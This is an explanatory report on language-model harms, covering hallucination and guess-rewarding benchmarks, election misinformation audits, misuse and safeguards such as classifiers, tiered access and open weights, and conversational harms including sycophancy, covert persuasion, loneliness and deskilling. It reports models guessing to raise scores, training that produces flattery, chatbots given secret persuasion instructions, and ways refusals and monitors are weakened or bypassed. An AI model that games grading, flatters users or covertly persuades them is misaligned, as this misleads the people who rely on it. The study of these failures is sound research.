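Misinformation can do more damage when it is rare. The 2021 report suggests that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people rely on it more. As an invented example, suppose each model gives 1,000 answers. The less accurate model makes 500 errors, but its users check 99% of its answers and miss only five errors. The more accurate model makes ten errors, and its users miss all ten because they check nothing. The result depends on how sharply checking falls as accuracy rises.

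In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later gave a mathematical account of the link between training and hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the test, if software accepts each statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability and rejects the rest. In simplified form, their result is:

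error rate when generating text ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − small corrections

The corrections are small when possible errors far outnumber truths, as they do for birthdays, and when the model's probabilities are about right on average. The factor of 2 arises because true statements make up only half of the test. Suppose the model gives almost no probability to true statements that should account for 20% of its output. Rejecting them adds ten percentage points to its error rate on the test. But the model must assign the missing 20% of probability to other statements, and nearly all of it goes to false ones.

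Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that isn't in its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of the share missing from it. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after basic training, even if every statement in the text is true.

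Other errors don't come from missing facts. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, even though the word was in the question.

*The System Hallucination Scale* (2026), a paper on how people judge a model's reliability, compares this theory with two others. The first is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues note that a model can avoid errors by always replying "I don't know". The two results are compatible because the proof counts any departure from the correct answer, including "I don't know", as a hallucination. The second theory is that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward false answers, because the people rating answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them.

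### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models still make false statements after later training because most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but can't lower it.

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and answer 70 correctly without guessing. The cautious model answers "I don't know" to the other 30, while the guessing model guesses on those 30 and gets six right.

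| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Guessing | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

With no penalty for errors, the guessing model wins despite its 24 false answers. If each error loses three points, its score drops to 76 − 72 = 4. Kalai and colleagues want the designers of the main tests to penalize errors like this. They think adding a few special hallucination tests would achieve little, since the main tests would still reward guessing.

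A penalty also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that its answer is correct. With one point for a correct answer and a loss of three for an error, the expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0, then an answer with probability p of being right scores 4p − 3 on average. Answering is therefore better than saying "I don't know" only if p is above 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with a 90% chance gains 0.6. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses this rule to test open models, and notes that the preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives the penalty as two points, which would lower the threshold to 67%.

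In general, a penalty of k points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is at least k/(k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a four-point penalty, and hence an 80% threshold, to products that look up documents before they answer. The test doesn't mention the penalty to the products, so it measures how readily they decline to answer in ordinary use.

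Kalai and colleagues prove their result about basic training. Their argument about grading is harder to establish because it depends on how much developers care about their rank on public leaderboards. The argument is plausible, since a developer whose model often says "I don't know" will look worse than its rivals on most tests.

### Wrong answers about voting and the news

A voter who believes a false deadline can lose the chance to vote, so elections are a useful test of misinformation. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the problem for the US broadcaster NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*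 (2026), 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted it might have registered too late. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the testers used an interface for developers. The nonprofit had compared answers from that interface with answers from the website and found them similar. Like the hiring audits, this test measured a hazard, and it did not measure how many people missed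 a vote.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found a higher rate of problems with a stricter standard. In June 2026, they put 15 ordinary voters' questions for each of ten states to six models with web search switched on. In English, 29% of the replies fell short. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. The share of accurate and complete replies fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, so the same weakness also belongs under discrimination.

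These figures probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for their recent changes in election law. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

The models did much better when a question contained a well-known falsehood, such as a claim about tampering with voting machines. No model endorsed more than 4% of these claims in English. Similarly, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments, and did better than search engines. Kalai and colleagues' theory may explain the difference, since many writers have discussed famous conspiracy theories, but a county's new rule on postal votes may appear on only one or two web pages.

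Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This measure is strict, because a single error counts against an answer however many claims it makes. If each answer made ten independent claims, and each claim had a 4.4% chance of being false, about 36% of answers would contain an error.

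The news site CyberScoop describes a study in which two models' error rates fell to zero when researchers retested them in three states in 2026. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in current primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. An incomplete answer can mislead without stating anything false, and the 2021 taxonomy counts such omissions as misinformation.

### Retrieval with citations

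One common mitigation is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the user's question, so that the model answers on the basis of both. The model is then much more likely to give a deadline from the retrieved document than one it learned in training. The developer can update the documents without retraining the model, and the user can follow a citation to check the answer. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that it would show US users voting information from the organisation Democracy Works.

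Retrieval can fail because the search finds an old page or because the model misreads a current one. If each of these two steps works 95% of the time, only about 90% of answers will be right. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested could search the web, yet 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's English replies drew on past elections.

De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, differed greatly in the number and kind of sources they cited. In the study that CyberScoop described, fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state's election website, although the researchers considered such a link the most useful thing an answer could give a voter. A citation protects users only if the source supports the claim and they read it. If they don't follow the link, the citation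 may make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Abstention

Developers can also encourage a model to abstain by rewarding "I don't know" during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If the reward were too large, the model would learn to abstain all the time.

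When a model abstains, it leaves some people without an answer they needed. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking eliminated hallucinations by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a test of 50 questions, but both models then declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered. A voter who gets no reply about a deadline can look elsewhere, and is probably better off than one who gets a wrong date. For someone who needs urgent first-aid advice, no answer may be worse than one that is probably right.

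How well a confidence threshold works also depends on how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to a set of answers, but only 60% of them are correct. With a three-point penalty, 80% is above the threshold, so the model will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points each time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a random guess and that a confident answer can be false. Models can repeat misconceptions common in their training text, and a threshold will catch few of these if the model assigns them high confidence.

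A confidence threshold also does not protect people from information hazards. If a model is 99% sure of a woman's address, then under the 75% rule it should give the address to her violent former husband. To protect her, developers have to train the model to decline because of what the answer would reveal, even when the answer is certain to be correct.

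## When is a harm the result of misuse?

A harm results from misuse when someone uses a model in order to cause it. A violent man who asks a chatbot for his former wife's address is misusing the chatbot, and the leak of her address is also an information hazard. Her sister would not be misusing the chatbot if she asked for the same address to send a birthday card. Weidinger and colleagues defined the misuse family by this intention in 2021, and they included both users and product developers who set out to cause harm.

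Misuse can cause harm even when the model works perfectly. Fraudsters, like other users, want a model that is accurate, fluent and good at following instructions. Improving accuracy, the usual remedy for misinformation, therefore doesn't prevent misuse and can make it more effective.

### Four kinds of misuse

The first kind of misuse is disinformation, which can have the same wording and do the same damage as misinformation but is meant to deceive. For example, a wrong voting deadline is misinformation if a chatbot gives it by mistake, but disinformation if a campaigner asks for it to trick opponents into staying at home.

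Weidinger and colleagues suggested that a campaigner could have a model write hundreds of texts and then pick the best. In 2021, it was still unclear whether this would be cheaper than hiring writers. They thought the biggest danger was a false impression of majority opinion, as when automated comments overwhelmed a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017. By one estimate, bots posted about a fifth of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. Both cases predate large language models, so they show only that people wanted to fake public opinion. A model could make the fakes harder to spot by wording each comment differently. It could also argue with readers individually, and experiments on persuasion test how well that works.

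Sending the first email in a scam was already cheap, but the conversation that follows is expensive because a person usually has to take over once a victim replies. Suppose 200 people reply to a scam, four of them would eventually pay $1,000 each, and each reply costs $10 of a worker's time. The fraudster takes in $4,000 and spends $2,000, for a profit of $2,000. Now suppose a model handles the first few messages and passes on only the 20 most promising people, including three of the four who would pay. The fraudster takes in $3,000 and spends $200, ignoring the cost of the model, so profit rises to $2,800 even though one fewer person is defrauded.

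A scammer can also train a model on someone's past messages and use it to impersonate them, for example to ask a relative for money. Weidinger and colleagues put cheating in exams under the same heading because the student passes off the model's work as their own.

The third kind of misuse is help with cyberattacks and weapons. In 2021, a person usually had to correct the code that models wrote. Weidinger and colleagues anticipated that later models would need less help to write malware (software designed to do damage) or code for autonomous weapons. They also cited an experiment in which GPT-2 wrote false reports of security threats and experts believed the reports. Such reports could distract experts from real flaws, so disinformation can also be part of a cyberattack.

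Surveillance and censorship once required huge numbers of people to read what others had written. A model can learn from a few examples to identify a particular type of text, and social networks use such classifiers to find hate speech. A government could use the same technique to find criticism of itself. This surveillance can harm even people whose messages nobody reads, because they may censor themselves if they expect to be monitored.

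Surveillance doesn't fit well under a definition of misuse based on intent. Officials who read dissidents' messages may believe they are protecting the public. DeepMind's heading is "Illegitimate surveillance and censorship", and legitimacy depends more on law and rights than on an official's intent. Legitimacy therefore seems a better test than intent for this kind of misuse.

### What a developer can see

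A developer often can't tell the purpose of a request from its text. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a request for an email in the voice of a famous journalist, which could be for entertainment or for a scam. A request to find a program's weaknesses could likewise come from its owner or from a thief. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues noted that learning what a user intends may be impractical or invade the user's privacy.

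Detecting machine-written text doesn't establish misuse, because people also use models for legitimate purposes, such as writing a charity's newsletter. One study found that Grover, a model that can write fake news, was also the best defence against its own output, but even a correct detection doesn't show why the text was written.

Much biological knowledge is "dual-use", meaning that it can serve both good and harmful ends. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping harmless requests, but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic thought most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary, but it doesn't show how many dangerous requests the remaining blocks stop.

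False alarms are hard to avoid because malicious requests are probably rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in a hundred is malicious.

A second check can help. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards first check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. A separate classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. The table continues the invented example with a second check that confirms 95% of the malicious requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

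| Check | Malicious requests flagged (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged (of 999,900) | Malicious share of flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second | 94 | 100 | 48% |

The second check handles about 10,000 requests instead of a million, so it can be slower and more thorough. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Even a perfect text classifier could not distinguish an owner from a thief who typed the same words.

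### From anticipated to observed

In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues listed only one kind of misuse, disinformation, as observed. By late 2026, government agencies were reporting cyberattacks that used AI.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used software in which AI agents carry out much of an attack. Its makers had designed it for red teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Whether the software is a safety measure or a criminal's tool therefore depends on who runs it and why.

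The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The software worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and was cheap to run. This is consistent with the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, which predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals.

Martin's article gives no number of incidents, and AI-assisted attacks can increase without a rise in attacks overall. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks a month and the share that use AI grows from 5% to 30%, AI-assisted attacks increase sixfold while the total stays the same. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in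 exploitation. The NCSC can count only the attacks it recognises. It described the current software as easy to detect but warned that future versions might be stealthier.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. (The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a US executive order requires.) Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not identify the attackers or the US agencies they targeted, and announced no arrests. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

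The NCSC and the FBI deal with real incidents, so their statements are good evidence that these attacks happen, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The statements also don't measure the damage.

According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The attacks therefore belong to the misuse family. Harm from an attack by an AI agent acting without a malicious person's direction would fall outside that family, however serious it was.

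Capability tests provide another kind of evidence. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write code that exploited a publicly known flaw in Windows. These results show a hazard rather than a harm, but if attackers can work that quickly, a company that takes a week to install a patch could be vulnerable for nearly all of that week.

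### Monitoring and account removal

In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues named limiting and monitoring the use of models as the main way to reduce disinformation. Monitoring helps because a pattern of requests can reveal an intention that a single request does not. A developer can learn little from one request to rewrite a bank's letter in a friendlier tone, but it can learn much more from 400 such requests, each for a letter to a different pensioner, and can then close the account.

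To find such patterns, the developer has to keep records of what people ask. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, Upstox reports. The company said it would use the data only for safety and security, not to train models, and would then delete it. A hospital or law firm might still reasonably object. Keeping records longer lets a developer detect schemes that develop more slowly, but it also increases the amount of private information a leak could expose.

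Closing a fraudster's account stops them only until they find another way to get access. They may turn to what the NCSC called "illegal API resellers", people who sell unauthorised access to a developer's models. Resale makes monitoring less effective because the developer may know who holds the account but not who is using it.

### One model, two versions

Under tiered access, a developer gives different people different capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through a verification programme. The two versions cost the same but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

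This arrangement addresses the problem of intent. If a security company and a criminal both ask how to break into a program, no filter can reliably tell them apart by the request alone. By checking the company beforehand, Anthropic gets information that the request doesn't contain. Axios reports that OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

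Vetted users can still cause harm, because an approved organisation may have a dishonest employee or a thief may steal its login details. A well-meaning independent researcher may also find it harder to qualify than a large company. Tiered access works best when the dangerous ability is specialised. The two versions of Anthropic's model differ in cybersecurity and biology, but a fraudster or propagandist mostly needs a model that writes well, which both versions do.

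Staged release temporarily limits who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the company expanded the programme in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the early release gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available.

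Giving defenders a head start is useful in cybersecurity because a flaw usually stays fixed once people install the patch. It is less useful against fraud or disinformation because software updates can't stop people from believing convincing lies.

### Open weights

All these measures are weaker or unavailable when the developer doesn't run the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and run the model on their own computers. The developer then sees no requests and has no account to close. The download also doesn't include the filters the developer runs alongside its own service. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can weaken those refusals through further training.

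A developer also cannot take back a model once people have downloaded its weights. It can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to misuse the old one can keep it. If only the developer runs the model, it can add a safeguard for every user on the day it discovers a dangerous ability.

ThreatRoundup's figures on one attack tool illustrate the problem, although the tool is open-source software rather than a model. The tool came out in July 2026, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. A count covering June to late November found 8,427 of its control panels exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them (90%) first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the figures suggest that removing the original did little to stop the tool from spreading.

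The NCSC named "cheap, capable open models" among the reasons for the lower cost of attacks, but Martin's article doesn't give the share of attacks that used them. Open models can also make staged release less effective. If an open model matches a restricted one six months later, defenders have had six months to prepare, but the restrictions then do much less to keep the ability from attackers.

Potential victims can still protect themselves, whatever model an attacker uses. The NCSC said ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The FBI advised organisations to replace permanent passwords for machines with short-lived ones, and to let software cut off a compromised account automatically, because a human may react too slowly. Neither measure requires knowing what a model's user intended.

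## What harms arise from conversation with a chatbot?

Human-computer interaction harms arise through conversation between a person and a chatbot, even when no single sentence is false, hateful or secret. Suppose a man with severe anxiety talks to a chatbot every night. Its breathing exercises are sound and its tone is kind, and he feels just well enough afterwards to put off seeing a doctor for a year. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues described this family as harm from users "overly trusting the language model, or treating it as human-like". These harms are grouped together because they arise through conversation, and the damage can be of almost any type.

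In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues had direct evidence for only one risk in the family, which was that assistants presented as women reinforce the idea that women are there to serve. They cited a study of five commercial voice assistants in South Korea, all of which had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. They classed overreliance, the loss of private information and manipulation as anticipated risks. Researchers have since run large experiments on some of these.

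### Human-likeness, trust and private matters

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as empathy or a stable character, to something that isn't human. Conversation encourages it because people are used to conversing only with other people. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which people responded socially to human-like chatbots even though they knew the chatbots were software. People also found information more credible when it came from a more human-like chatbot.

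Extra credibility can lead to overreliance, which means trusting or depending on a system more than its reliability warrants. For example, a woman might check tax advice whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 5%. If she knows that a chatbot is right 90% of the time, she checks all its answers. If a friendlier manner convinces her that it is right 97% of the time, she stops checking, and the one answer in ten that is still wrong misleads her. Anthropomorphism can also shift blame, because a user who thinks of the chatbot as an adviser with its own intentions may hold it responsible instead of the company that made it.

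People also reveal more private information to a chatbot when it seems human. In one study that Weidinger and colleagues cite, people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. People may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a friend, because they don't expect it to judge them. In an 11-country survey by the youth organisation Young Life, described in Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), most respondents who had an AI companion said they found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

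Users can reveal sensitive information to a chatbot in conversation, whereas with an information hazard the model is usually the one that reveals it. In an example from the 2021 report, a user asks a chatbot what to cook, and it asks how they are feeling. A company could use the answer to suggest a recipe, or to work out when the user is most likely to buy something on impulse. Confiding in a chatbot can also do good, for instance if someone too ashamed to talk to a doctor describes their symptoms for the first time, but much depends on what the company does with the record.

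### How training produces flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A chatbot might praise a hopeless business plan, or agree with whichever person in a family quarrel is using it. Training on people's preferences can produce this behaviour even if nobody intends it.

Suppose raters compare two replies to a flawed business plan, one that praises it and one that points out the flaw, and 60% of them prefer the praise. A reward model usually converts such choices into scores, and the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, but with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the standard mathematical solution is

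odds of praise after training = odds before × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

Suppose the model originally praised such plans half the time, so the odds of praise were 1. If β is 1, the odds rise to 1.5, and the model praises 60% of the plans, in line with the raters. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model praises 98% of the plans, even though the raters only mildly preferred praise. Real training is more complicated, and raters who value accuracy counteract this effect.

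In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. OpenAI's routine tests had looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy.

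Designing for engagement can have the same effect without any ratings. If 70% of users return the next day to a frank version of a chatbot and 72% return to a flattering one, a company that chooses by return rate will release the flattering version, without anyone there deciding that flattery is desirable. Weidinger and colleagues compared chatbots to video sites' recommender systems, which researchers had found to induce excessive use. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, suspect a similar motive behind assistants' frequent offers to say more at the end of long answers, but they call this observation anecdotal.

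### Companionship and loneliness

People who enjoy talking to a chatbot may come to depend on it emotionally or spend less time with other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

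People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but this could have been due to the season, since everyone in the study used a chatbot. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. For the same amount of use, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, although the advantage disappeared with heavy use.

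Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead tested the effect of giving up chatbots. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, roughly equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

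About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not mainly looking for company. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. If that explains the result, even a good answer about a spreadsheet can make someone slightly lonelier by replacing a conversation with a colleague.

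The experiment is good evidence of cause, but participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The study also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and these people may be the most dependent users. Zhao and colleagues found an even larger difference two weeks after the experiment, but by then only 66% of the one-day group were still responding, compared with 76% of the two-week group.

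Much of the public concern is about young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries for a study published in November 2026. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions have not replaced human friends for most of them.

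Gallup's researchers caution that they cannot tell whether loneliness leads to AI companionship or the reverse. The pattern could arise even if companions had no effect on loneliness. In an invented group of 1,000 young people, 300 are lonely. Half of those 300 try an AI companion, as do a quarter of the other 700.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 150 | 175 | 46% |
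| Don't use one | 150 | 525 | 22% |

Companion chatbot users are twice as likely to be lonely, purely because lonely people were more likely to sign up. Zhao and colleagues' experiment makes it more plausible that chatbots cause some loneliness, but its participants mostly used ChatGPT for tasks, so it provides little evidence about teenagers with AI friends.

### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

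In 2022, the evidence for manipulation was mostly indirect. For example, Weidinger and colleagues cited an experiment in which two programs negotiating with each other had learned to deceive. There is now much better evidence on how far chatbots can change people's minds.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

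The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information.

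Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and one with AI raised it by 21 pence. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

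All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. In the study, 3,160 people used a chatbot built by the researchers for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

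Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, showed a barely statistically significant covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations and an open effect of 0.36.

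Part of the explanation is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject at all. Velez and colleagues adjusted for this by dividing the average effect by the difference in exposure. The instructions had raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so

effect on those exposed ≈ 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The typical covert conversation included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the typical open one.

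The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, when it was likely to be strongest, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10, though these people were not a random group.

Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it was biased, and less willing to recommend it. A company that made its chatbot push harder would risk losing customers, so secret instructions look like a weak tool for changing opinion. Even so, if the 1-point estimate is right, a chatbot with two million voters among its users could shift 20,000 votes. Anyone who gave such instructions to cause harm would also be misusing the model.

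### Deskilling and addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that AI developers and researchers neglect two harms from relying on chatbots, addiction and deskilling (the gradual loss of abilities that people stop practising). They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Only ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health, of which two concerned addiction and none deskilling. Documents that seven developers published about their models showed a similar pattern.

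They suggest several reasons. Laws already cover discrimination and illegal content, while few cover dependence. A slur is visible in a single reply, but the loss of a skill takes months to appear. Companies also have little financial reason to encourage less use of their products.

The count is good evidence that these topics get little attention at AI conferences, but a keyword search can miss papers that use other terms. Researchers may also publish such work in medical, psychology or education journals, the source of much of Chalkidis and Søgaard's own evidence. The taxonomies did not overlook the problem completely, since Weidinger and colleagues warned of "addictive applications" in 2021. Whether ten papers is too few also depends on how serious the harms are.

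The evidence for deskilling is mixed. Two of the main studies are surveys in which people who relied more on AI reported or showed less critical thinking, but this may be because people who think less critically rely on AI more. Another study, by Budzyń and colleagues, found that doctors performed colonoscopies less well after becoming used to AI assistance. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe the procedures as randomly assigned, but the study's title includes the word "observational", so other changes over the same period may explain the decline.

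Experiments on learning are more convincing. In a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants, Wiles and colleagues found that those with AI did better at data science tasks but were worse at answering technical questions about them. Shen and Tamkin found that novice programmers with access to AI understood their code less well. These people failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. A student who never learns to find errors in code may still be worse off than an expert whose skills fade a little, because the expert can practise again.

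The evidence so far seems weaker for addiction than for poor learning, though both harms probably deserve more research. Under the definition Chalkidis and Søgaard use, an addict repeatedly fails to control a behaviour and continues it despite serious harm, so heavy use alone doesn't qualify. AI addiction is not yet a formal diagnosis. The main evidence comes from surveys of people who already use AI, including about 600 users of friendship apps. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the studies rely on self-reports at a single point in time, and that nobody has good data on how common the problem is.

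### Why tests of single replies miss these harms

Most safety tests score one reply at a time, which works for a slur or a leaked phone number but doesn't work well for sycophancy. Suppose one user submits an essay as their own and the model rates it excellent, then another user submits the same essay as a rival's and the model rates it weak. Either verdict might be defensible on its own, so a tester can see the fault only by comparing the two.

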